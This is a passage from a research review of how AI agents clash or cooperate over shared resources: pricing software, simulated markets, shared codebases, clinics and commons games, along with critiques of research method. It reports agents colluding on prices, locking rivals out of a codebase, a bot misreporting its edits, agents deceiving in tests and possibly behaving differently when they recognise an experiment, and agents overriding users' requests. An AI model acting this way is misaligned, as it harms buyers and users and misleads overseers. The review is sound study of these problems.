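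Tacit coordination is hard to ban because the same conduct can be competitive. A station that matches its neighbour's price cut saves drivers money that day, but if it always matches within minutes, the neighbour has no reason to cut. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) analyses a market in which two sellers each choose a rule for responding quickly to the other's price. In the simplest version, with only two possible prices, both sellers end up charging the monopoly price under standard assumptions about profits. They do so without contacting each other, so a court would find no agreement to punish.

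Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag those that keep prices high by punishing rivals' price cuts. Authorities can inspect a program's responses, unlike a manager's intentions. But it is difficult to decide which responses to forbid, because a ban on matching price cuts would also protect sellers from competition.

Governments can instead restrict when sellers change their prices, but this may not help buyers. Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (2026) estimates that the rule raised margins on petrol by 5 to 6 cents a litre, and finds no significant effect on diesel. The increase for petrol is larger than the 3.2 cents in the draft study of pricing software. A station that cuts its price now has to wait until noon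 to restore it, which makes cuts more costly. The estimate comes from a short period around the change, during an energy crisis, and the effect weakened after the first days.

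## What each research method can and cannot show

Each method in this field involves a compromise. The petrol and rental studies covered markets with real customers, but the researchers could not inspect the pricing software. In the simulated markets, researchers knew every seller's instructions but used a formula to simulate customers.

| Method | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Mathematical games | What would agents with given goals and options do? |
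| Trained agents in artificial worlds | What behaviour do given rewards produce when nobody prescribes it? |
| Language-model experiments | What do particular models do in a particular situation with particular instructions? |
| Logs of deployed systems | What did agents do when no researcher had arranged the situation? |
| Statistical studies of markets | What happened to prices where sellers adopted the software? |

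### Strengths and typical errors

A mathematical game makes its assumptions explicit, so anyone can change one and recalculate. In the worked example at the start, raising the link strength c increased the value of blocking more than it increased the value of restraint. The typical error is to expect real agents to play the game's solution. In theory, restraint collapses when everyone knows which round is the last, but some of Borah's kings took little until the final round. Researchers can also choose the wrong solution as a benchmark, as when overload studies compare self-interested agents with agents that toss coins.

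Training agents from scratch can show that they come into conflict without being told to, as they did in Gathering. But researchers may mistake one stage of training for the final result. If Perolat and colleagues had stopped after 1,200 episodes, they would have concluded that their agents ruin a shared stock but don't fight over it.

Language-model experiments let researchers rerun the same situation with one thing changed. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed food orders with and without a check for unread messages, which showed how much of the improvement was luck. An experiment on one model cannot show how all agents behave, though people often read it that way. GPT-4 sellers charged more than the competitive price with either of two prompts, but DeepSeek sellers given the milder prompt mostly did not.

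Logs contain disputes that no experimenter would have thought of, such as the one caused by a Wikipedia bot that deleted parts of references while reporting that it had rescued them. However, the easiest events to count may not be disputes. For example, most reverts between Wikipedia bots were routine maintenance.

Statistical studies of markets measure effects on real customers. Their typical error is to attribute to pricing software the effect of something else that changed at the same time. The petrol study reduced this risk by comparing markets where all, some or none of the stations had adopted the software.

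### Prompt wording

Wording can affect behaviour more than the conditions an experiment is meant to test. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. The researchers described the same strategic character in different formats, with 30 runs of each format. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain description and 23.0% with a more descriptive one. The largest difference between formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

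When GPT-5.2 played against four simple programs, the same change of wording shifted its cooperation by only 27 points on average. Two language-model agents can react to each other, so a small initial difference may grow. For DeepSeek, the change of wording had a smaller effect against another language-model agent than against the programs. Running the same prompt more often would not reveal either effect.

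Stating the payoffs can also change what agents choose. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), 14 models faced dilemmas in everyday language, with and without explicit payoffs. In two of the games, adding the payoffs raised the share of choices that matched the Nash equilibrium by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share that gave the best joint result by 10.6. Many of the experiments in earlier sections gave agents explicit scores, so the agents may look more selfish there than they would be when handling an ordinary request.

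Changes that leave a game's incentives the same can still affect behaviour. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied payoffs by constants from 0.01 to 1,000, and cooperation averaged over five models varied by about 15 points. Cooperation also differed between prompt languages, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts used different wording for the objective, so language may not be the cause.

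A simulation's result sometimes comes from the instructions in its prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) audited 576 simulations of social behaviour from 350 papers. It reproduced one in which fake news spread among agents whose prompt told them to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%.

### Few runs and copies of one model

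*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports averages over six to ten runs per model for a game in which players contribute to a common fund. So few runs leave a lot of uncertainty. If something happens in three of six runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is 12% to 88%, compared with 41% to 59% if it happens in 60 of 120. An agent that attacks in a third of all trials has about a 9% chance of never attacking in six trials.

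More rounds don't make up for too few runs, because rounds in the same run depend on each other. Four Gemini sellers opened at a price of 3.00 and stayed there for 200 rounds, which counts as only one observation of where a market settles.

Most of the experiments also filled every role with copies of one model. In the *PIMMUR* audit, 85% of simulations met the standard for diverse agents, but a simulation could meet it by giving copies of one model different backgrounds. Such copies can still make the same mistake together, as when almost all the simulated drivers avoided the less crowded road.

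Testing copies of one model is a reasonable way to study how one company's fleet of agents will behave, but it is less informative about competitors that use different models. The markets with both Gemini and Claude sellers showed that the results for each model alone can't simply be averaged to predict how a mixture will behave.

### Agents that recognise the experiment

The training data of language models includes descriptions of many classic experiments. The *PIMMUR* researchers gave six recent models the instructions from the simulations and asked them to infer each one's purpose. The models were right in 65% of cases overall, 62% for simulations of markets and prices, and 91% for public goods and common-pool resources. In a pilot with older models, the overall figure was 51%. The researchers think recognition increases as models become more capable, but the pilot covered only 39 papers,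 so the selection of papers could explain part of the rise.

A model that can identify an experiment when asked might not think about it while taking part. *Trilemma* (2026), a multi-agent study of honesty and confidentiality, offers evidence from agents' own reasoning. A judging model flagged 140 of 350 agents for awareness of a test or simulation. The flag did not always indicate suspicion of a test, since 38 of the flagged agents reasoned only about how the environment ran, for example that its clock advanced whenever they used a tool.

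It is harder to show that awareness changes behaviour. In two of the *Trilemma* roles, 30% of agents with this limited awareness avoided deception, compared with 19% of those that voiced no awareness. But only ten agents had this limited awareness, all ran on two versions of GLM-5.3, and they avoided deception at those models' usual rates.

Changing the cues that could help agents recognise an experiment gives better evidence of whether recognition affects their behaviour. *PIMMUR* reproduced a simulation in which groups of three agents decide who is a friend and who is an enemy. In the original, 61% of groups ended in the pattern predicted by a well-known theory of social balance. When the theory was made harder to recognise and agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, only 34% did. The agents also had less information, so recognition may not be the only cause. In the Sugarscape-style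 trials, GPT-4o attacked less often when told it was in a simulation game, which also suggests that such cues affect behaviour, but there were few of those trials.

According to the audit, 91% of papers broke at least one of its six principles. That figure does not apply directly to research on AI agents themselves, because the principles are for simulations meant to represent people, and one of them requires comparison with human data. Whether agents recognise that they are in an experiment still matters in such research, because they may then behave differently than they would in ordinary work.

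### Automated judges and outdated models

Researchers often use a language model to decide whether an act was hostile or whether another agent had consented to it. The result can depend on which model they choose. When *PIMMUR* asked six models which simulations had prompts free of unnecessary steering, GPT-5.6 Terra approved 28% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 73%.

They also compared the models with human judgments on 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa:

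κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when judges agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If chance would produce 50% agreement and two judges agree 75% of the time, kappa is 0.5. The six models' kappas averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.24 to 0.61. These figures apply only to judgments about steering, so a study of disputes needs its own check against human judgments.

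Even a sound result can quickly become outdated. Small models failed at GovSim in 2024, but a newer one succeeded, and Anthropic's older and newer models ended the codebase dispute very differently. Scenarios and code therefore tend to stay useful longer than the rates measured with them, if other researchers can run them on new models.

### Why a count of incidents is not a frequency

Suppose two platforms record disputes between the agents that use them. An encounter here is any occasion when one agent could have blocked another.

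| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Disputes | 10 | 20 |
| Disputes per 100 encounters | 1.0 | 0.2 |

A list of incidents can show that something happens but not how often, because it leaves out the number of encounters, called the exposure. Anthropic's report of a single turf war in a shared directory has this limitation. Exposure also matters when comparing platforms. If platform B has twice as many disputes as platform A but ten times as many encounters, an encounter on A is five times as likely to lead to a dispute.

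A measured rate also depends on the share of disputes that users notice. If users notice half of the disputes on platform A but only a tenth of those on platform B, the true numbers are 20 and 200, and the true rate is 2 per 100 encounters on both.

False alarms can also distort comparisons of dispute rates between platforms. Suppose platform A has 10 real disputes in 1,000 encounters and platform B has 20 in 10,000, so A's rate is five times B's. A judging model that finds every real dispute but also wrongly flags 1% of peaceful encounters will report about 20 disputes on A and 120 on B. A's rate will then appear less than twice as high as B's.

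The rate per encounter can also miss restraint. Agents that keep to separate files have few encounters, and this may be exactly how they avoid trouble. It is therefore useful to report both parts of the calculation:

disputes per hour = encounters per hour × disputes per encounter

### Isolating an indirect link

Agents in a realistic simulation may compete for customers, exchange messages and trade with each other at the same time. If conflict arises, it is hard to tell which of these interactions caused it. To separate them, researchers can switch off messages and trade, then vary only scarcity or the overlap between the agents' markets. They can then restore messages alone, trade alone, and finally both.

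Suppose such an experiment gave the following invented rates of disputes per 100 encounters.

| Direct links | Little market overlap | Much market overlap | Effect of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Messages | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Trade | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Messages and trade | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The first row shows the effect of competing for the same customers. Messages remove most of this effect, and trade removes some of it but adds disputes when overlap is low. A researcher who tested only the last row would conclude that overlap hardly matters. Reliably detecting a difference between 2% and 8% takes about 200 independent encounters in each condition, and more if many encounters come from the same run.

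The agents need the same means of blocking each other, at the same cost, in every condition. Each seller should also be able to reach the same number of customers whatever the overlap. Otherwise, the effect of competition can't be separated from the effect of having fewer customers. Scarcity is harder to isolate because an agent with fewer supplies is worse off even when alone. Running one agent alone with the reduced supply measures that part of the effect. Paliskara and colleagues included a single-user control in two of their four settings.

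Researchers must also check that the direct links are off. For example, agents in the clinic's silent teams could still leave notes on patients' records. The experiments described so far meet only some of this design's requirements. Gathering varied scarcity and let agents attack, but it had no messages or trade to restore. The energy study varied scarcity without messages, but its agents could not block each other.

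Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a real society of agents needs individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and enough scale and sustained interaction to produce patterns that no single agent explains. Current simulations lack some of these features. Social simulations often give agents cooperative goals. Economic experiments give them competing goals, but often involve only two agents and a fixed set of actions. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has the scale, but its public records don't show how many posts result from users' direct instructions.

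Lee and colleagues want researchers to turn these properties into adjustable settings, such as the range of actions open to each agent. They acknowledge that causes become harder to identify as a simulation grows more complex. Many disputes can be studied without simulating a whole society, since sabotage occurred with only three agents on one codebase. Scale matters more for questions such as whether selfish strategies spread, because groups of 4 and 64 agents had very different results.

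### Export similarity and armed conflict

Researchers in international relations have had to separate direct and indirect links without being able to run experiments. Most of their studies of trade and war tested whether two states that trade with each other fight less. *From Economic Competition to Military Combat* (Chatagnier and Kavaklı, 2017) tested whether states that sell similar goods to the rest of the world fight more.

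Chatagnier and Kavaklı studied pairs of states using trade data from 1962 to 2000. The data divided exports into nearly 1,300 categories, according to Bocconi University, where Kavaklı worked. For each pair, they measured how much the two states relied on the same exports. In an article for InsideSources, Chatagnier gives oil exporters as an example of high similarity and Iraq and Burundi as one of low similarity.

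A simple measure of export overlap, though not necessarily theirs, adds up the smaller of the two states' shares in each category. If one state's exports are 70% oil and 30% wheat, and another's are 50% oil and 50% cars, their overlap is 50%. Both may depend on the same oil buyers even if they sell nothing to each other.

The researchers controlled for direct trade between the two states, which could itself affect conflict, and for distance, forms of government, military balance and economic development. States with similar exports were still more likely to fight, and the effect was stronger for manufactured goods than for raw materials. Bocconi University reports that the chance of some kind of conflict rose from 10% to 25%, but does not say over what period or for what change in similarity.

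Chatagnier writes in InsideSources that direct trade was associated with less conflict between states with similar exports, but with slightly more between states whose exports were very different. The experimental design above could detect this sort of interaction because it restores trade at both levels of overlap.

The study cannot prove that competition caused the conflicts. States with similar exports may share other traits that the researchers did not measure, and conflict can change what states sell and to whom. Flores (2020) points out in *Trade Patterns as a Source of Militarized Conflict* that research in this area is also limited because standard data on military disputes record each dispute for the pair as a whole, without distinguishing what each state did to the other.

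Flores used records of military acts by one state against another, and tried to account for reverse causation by predicting trade between each pair of states from trade with other countries of similar size. He found more conflict between states that competed for the same export markets, but less between states that bought from the same suppliers, so we can't assume that every indirect link has the same effect.

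What two states trade directly may matter as well as how much they trade. *Beyond Ricardo* (2012) links less conflict between two states to trade in similar goods, such as different brands of the same product. This is compatible with Chatagnier and Kavaklı's result, because two states can exchange such goods while competing for buyers elsewhere.

### A dataset on pairs of agents

These findings should not be applied to AI agents. Chatagnier and Kavaklı think domestic business lobbies drive much of the effect, and agents have none. An agent's owner can also copy it, change its instructions or replace its model overnight. Researchers can still organise their data the same way, with a separate record of how each agent treats each of the others in each period.

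| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Shared customers, files or resources before any dispute | A dispute can drive an agent away and reduce the overlap |
| Every opportunity to block, including those not taken | Without peaceful encounters there is no rate |
| Which agent acted against which, and in what order | A record for the pair as a whole can't separate attack from retaliation |
| Trade and messages between the two agents | Either may raise or lower the number of disputes |
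| Each agent's model, owner and instructions | Agents that share these may behave alike |
| How each dispute came to light | Some platforms will notice more disputes than others |

A dataset of agent pairs would have to include pairs that never clashed. It would also contain less independent evidence than its size suggests. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, but each agent belongs to 99 of them, so one faulty, aggressive agent could make conflict look widespread.

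Platforms are best placed to collect such data, although much of it would be confidential. They could also assign some of the overlap themselves, for example by choosing at random which agents share a job queue. If pairs with more overlap then had more disputes, that would be good evidence that the overlap caused them, evidence that researchers cannot get by observing states.

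## What raises and lowers disputes and cooperation across the cases

The eight cases differ in what the agents share, what they know about each other and what researchers counted.

| Case | Shared resource | What agents can observe | Can they communicate? | What researchers counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's bots | Article pages | Each page and its history | No, but their owners can | Reverts between bots | At most about 4% were conflict |
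| Learning agents in Gathering | Apples that grow back | The map around them | No | Shots per unit of time | More shots when apples were scarcer |
| GovSim | A stock of fish, grass or clean water | Every agent's catch | Yes | Months the stock lasted, and excessive harvests | Most 2024 models emptied the stock early |
| Service with fixed capacity | Room for one or two requests | Past demand | No | Rounds with an overload | Groups of four overloaded it more often than coin-tossers |
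| Several users' agents | A budget, calendar, order or queue | Mostly each other's jobs or bookings | In some versions | Value of finished work, or requests met | One coordinator usually did better than separate agents |
| Incompatible tasks on one codebase | One live backend | The server and its files | By leaving files and notes | How each episode ended | Older models fought on, while the newest reached truces |
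| Simulated sellers | Customers | Rivals' past prices | In some versions | Prices and profits | Prices were often above the competitive level |
| Petrol stations and landlords | Drivers and tenants | Public prices, or advice based on pooled data | No known direct channel | Margins and rents | Margins rose where all stations in a small market used software |

The studies measure harm in different units, such as reverts, shots and cents per litre of petrol, so their results don't show which kind of agent is most prone to conflict. But we can compare whether a change in one factor made harm more or less common within each study.

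### Scarcity

Researchers have isolated the effect of scarcity better than that of most other factors. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back, and the energy study varied how quickly a shared reserve refilled. Both found more harm when supplies were short. The learning agents in Leibo's study shot at each other, while the households in the energy study, which had no means of attack, emptied the reserve.

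Later experiments with language models found no such rise in attacks. This is probably because scarcity makes excluding a rival more valuable only until too little is left to take, and because the experiments differed in how much an agent lost by attacking.

Scarcity causes overload in a simpler way when agents don't reduce their requests to match a smaller capacity. This happened with Johnson's adaptive agents, which did not know the capacity, but not with agents that knew the capacity and decided by coin toss.

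Disputes also arise without scarcity. AnomieBOT and CyberBot II had plenty of pages to edit but came into conflict because of a bug. Whether agents can divide what they share may matter more than scarcity. They can divide a computing budget, for example, but not a live backend. No experiment has tested this by making a divisible resource indivisible while holding everything else constant.

### Number of agents

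Restraint usually gets harder as a group grows, because each agent bears a smaller share of the damage it does. Willis and colleagues tested this most directly by comparing groups of different sizes that drew on the same kind of stock.

Adding sellers makes both collusion and cheating more profitable. In the simulated market described earlier, the monopoly profit is 1.5 times the competitive profit with two sellers and 2.5 times with four. But when the others charge the monopoly price, a seller can raise its profit for that round by up to 22% with two sellers and 76% with four by cutting its price. If any cut leads to competitive prices from then on, a seller will keep its price high only if it values the next round's profit at least 0.39 times as much as this round's with two sellers, and 0.56 times as much with four. This fits the laboratory experiments that Lee cites, in which collusion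 was harder to sustain with more firms. Collusion is still possible in larger groups, since Keppo and colleagues' five sellers charged more than the competitive price.

The mechanism is different in teams that share a computing budget, where the largest teams probably did badly because nobody took charge. The teams also had different jobs, so size was not the only difference between them. Anthropic varied the number of agents building a game together. As the number grew, the share of changes they merged fell steeply with older models but much less with newer ones.

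### Similarity

Similar agents tend to make the same choice, so they crowd onto the same road and easily settle on the same price. This tendency helps them when they gain by matching and harms them when they gain by choosing differently, as in Sinishaw and colleagues' games.

Agents that overload a service may all request too often or all request at the same moments, and the two problems need different remedies. Mori and Johnson's measurements suggest that their agents requested too often. In groups of three agents assigned the same personality, the summary measure implies a typical correlation between agents' choices of only about 0.14 or less, yet optimistic groups overloaded the service in most rounds. The measure counts an agent that always makes the same choice as uncorrelated with the others, so it cannot detect similarity among agents that always request. Randomising when such agents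 make requests would do little good, but a quota would help.

Telling agents to do the opposite of what most others would do did not solve the problem either. Groups given this instruction still overloaded the service in 70% of rounds. Mori and Johnson suggest that after a crowded round, each agent expected the others to stay away, so they all followed the instruction by going.

Similar agents can also use too little of a resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports groups that left capacity idle even though their members had evidence that it had increased.

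Using different models can reduce overload, though the evidence is mixed. Johnson's diverse agents overloaded a scarce service less than he calculated for adaptive agents that all ran the same model. He writes that diversity among models increases overload when capacity is scarce, but there he is comparing diverse agents with coin-tossers that know the capacity. Part of the reason diversity can help is that agents with different models move together in smaller groups. If seven agents all move together, the variance of their total demand is proportional to 7² = 49. If they split into independent groups of three, three and one, it is proportional to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. For seven independent agents, it is proportional to 7.

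In markets, Lee varied only the mix of models and found no reliable reduction in collusion. He cites Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who found that two sellers using models from different providers colluded about as much as two using models from the same provider. Prices fell further when Keppo and colleagues gave sellers different levels of patience or information. Competing sellers' use of different AI companies may therefore not protect buyers, since the sellers may still want the same thing and see the same prices.

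### Communication

Discussion reduced overuse in GovSim and helped sellers collude. In both cases, the agents used messages to agree on a limit that made them better off as a group. The fishing agents agreed on a maximum catch and the sellers on a minimum price, and these limits affected outsiders differently.

In the clinic, agents had less need for a joint plan, and they could already share information through patients' notes. In the scenarios with scattered facts, Paliskara and colleagues examined the urgent patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to book in time. In 57% of these cases, the agent handling the patient had every relevant fact by its last action but still did not make the booking, so more messages could not have given it any fact it lacked. More messages might have helped Sonnet 5 teams more, because a single agent held all the facts at any point in only 47% of their missed cases.

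GPT-5.6-terra was the only model whose clinic teams did better with messages, by 3.2 percentage points, but a technical fault may explain much of the gain. The software shut down agents that gave five empty replies in a row, which happened far more often in this model's teams without messages. At least 63 urgent patients called back to an agent that had been shut down, and none got a booking in time.

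Messages also have to arrive before the agent acts. In the food orders and bookings, teams honoured a user's request in 56% to 68% of episodes, depending on the model, when the agent completing the order received the request beforehand, and in 19% to 36% when it didn't. Some of this difference may have other causes, but blocking orders until agents had read their messages also improved the results, which is stronger evidence that timing matters.

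Even timely messages don't guarantee that agents will make different choices. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to each other. Mori and Johnson cite an experiment by Takata and colleagues in which 20 language-model agents could talk before deciding whether to go to a bar. Attendance still settled slightly above the bar's limit.

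When agents search for different things, communication can help them divide the work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents developed specialities and found many flaws that agents working separately had missed. But in the parts of the code that both groups searched, the cost per flaw was similar.

The studies of GovSim, of several users' agents and of Anthropic's sellers varied only, or almost only, communication. The clinic is a partial exception, because sending a message there also ended an agent's turn.

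### Capability

In Mori and Johnson's study, larger models overloaded a service more often than smaller ones, while Anthropic's most capable model reached the most truces. The comparison behind the first result is weak, but even if the result holds, the two situations reward different behavior. Mori and Johnson's scoring rewards frequent requests, whereas a long fight over a codebase can ruin every agent's work, so an agent that understands what the others want has good reason to stop fighting.

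This suggests that capability makes agents better at whatever their situation rewards. The learning agents with larger networks fought more in Gathering and cooperated more in Wolfpack, which fits this explanation. The newest Claude models fit it too, since they often locked the other agents out before making peace. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks do not necessarily coordinate better, and can use force sooner.

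People who set prices show a similar pattern. Fish and colleagues cite research by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with lower skills favoured undercutting competitors and overestimated how much they would gain from it. Buyers may therefore benefit when the people or programs setting prices are less capable.

But rewards can't explain every failure to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents that could help each other without losing anything themselves. Some ignored the group's result even when told to cooperate, and more capable models sometimes cooperated less. The researchers distinguished agents that could not carry out the task from agents that could but withheld help. Clear procedures improved the first group's results, and very small rewards for helping improved the second group's. Some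 agents' private reasoning showed that they had treated the task as a competition, although nothing in it required them to compete.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that models trained to reason cooperated less in games where players contribute to a common fund. Its models are now old, and the pattern does not hold everywhere. In GovSim, the most capable models of 2024 preserved the stock longest, probably because they could work out how much was safe to take. An agent's willingness to hold back makes a difference only if the agent knows what restraint would achieve.

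Few experiments have varied capability alone. Leibo and colleagues changed the size of the networks, and the energy study raised the reasoning effort. Comparing an older commercial model with a newer one does not isolate capability, because the company may also have changed other parts of the training. More capable models also do not behave better in every way. Agents changed another user's order or booking against that user's request in 72% of team episodes with Opus 5 and 74% with the smaller Sonnet 5.

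### Rules and authority

Written instructions worked well in the clinic but poorly against collusion, except with the GPT-5-mini sellers that obeyed a simple ban. The clinic's instructions described what the clinic wanted, and following them did not conflict with helping a patient. Sellers that obey a ban on collusion, however, give up profit they were also instructed to pursue. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, agents colluded much less when a program detected violations and imposed penalties.

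Agents may also break a rule without knowing it. An agent told to consult everyone before ordering could not see that a message was waiting, which is probably why the check for unread messages worked better than the house rules.

An authority seems to help mainly by deciding whose work comes first. In the queue for releasing code, teams put the more valuable of two changes first in only 19% to 49% of the pairs they merged, compared with the 50% expected from a random order. Coordinators did so in 97% to 100% of pairs. Naming a leader may achieve little on its own. When Anthropic appointed one agent as chief executive of the group building a game and told the others to take assignments from it, the results hardly changed.

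Researchers changed little else when they tested the unread-message check. It is harder to separate the effects of the collusion penalties and Wikipedia's administrators from those of other differences.

### Who benefits from cooperation

A result that looks cooperative may serve the agents' instructions, their users or outsiders, and often not all of them.

| Outcome | Agents' scores or instructions | Users | Outsiders |
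|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing agents keep to a safe limit | Each can catch more over time | They gain | Usually little effect |
| Sellers keep prices high | Profits rise | The sellers gain | Buyers pay more |
| Two agents lose a tournament and hand over the code | Two of three instructions fail | One gains and two lose | The application can keep running |
| All three agents stop and call for a human | All instructions wait | They can choose | The application can keep running |
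| An agent stays away from an overloaded service | It scores a point | Its user gets no service | There is less strain on the service |

The last row shows how an agent's score can differ from what its user wants. Mori and Johnson calculate that when three agents share a service with room for one, the average number that score a point is highest if each requests it half the time. That average is 0.75 per round, compared with 0.67 if each requests it a third of the time. But users then get less service, with 0.38 requests handled per round instead of 0.44, and the operator's overload rate rises from 26% to 50%.

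An agent's restraint can also hurt its user. Mori and Johnson classed 38 agents as conservative because they seldom requested the service. Their longest waits averaged 73.5 rounds, and three agents got no service at all in 100 rounds. Someone who saw only a low overload rate would not know that some users never got what they needed.

Gains and losses can also be uneven within a group, so a better total for the group can still leave one user with nothing. When a selfish newcomer joined the agents in GovSim, the equality of their catches fell from 94 to 72 on a scale where 100 means equal shares. Piatti and colleagues therefore reported equality separately from the total catch. In the shared computing budget, Opus 5 teams spread the results more evenly among users than Sonnet 5 or GPT teams did.

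Sellers also benefit unequally from high prices. In Lee's mixed markets, DeepSeek sellers earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Of the three models whose prices usually settled, Gemini did the most to keep prices up and earned the least, because the others charged slightly less and took some of its customers. A regulator that penalised only the seller leading prices upwards would miss the sellers that profited most.
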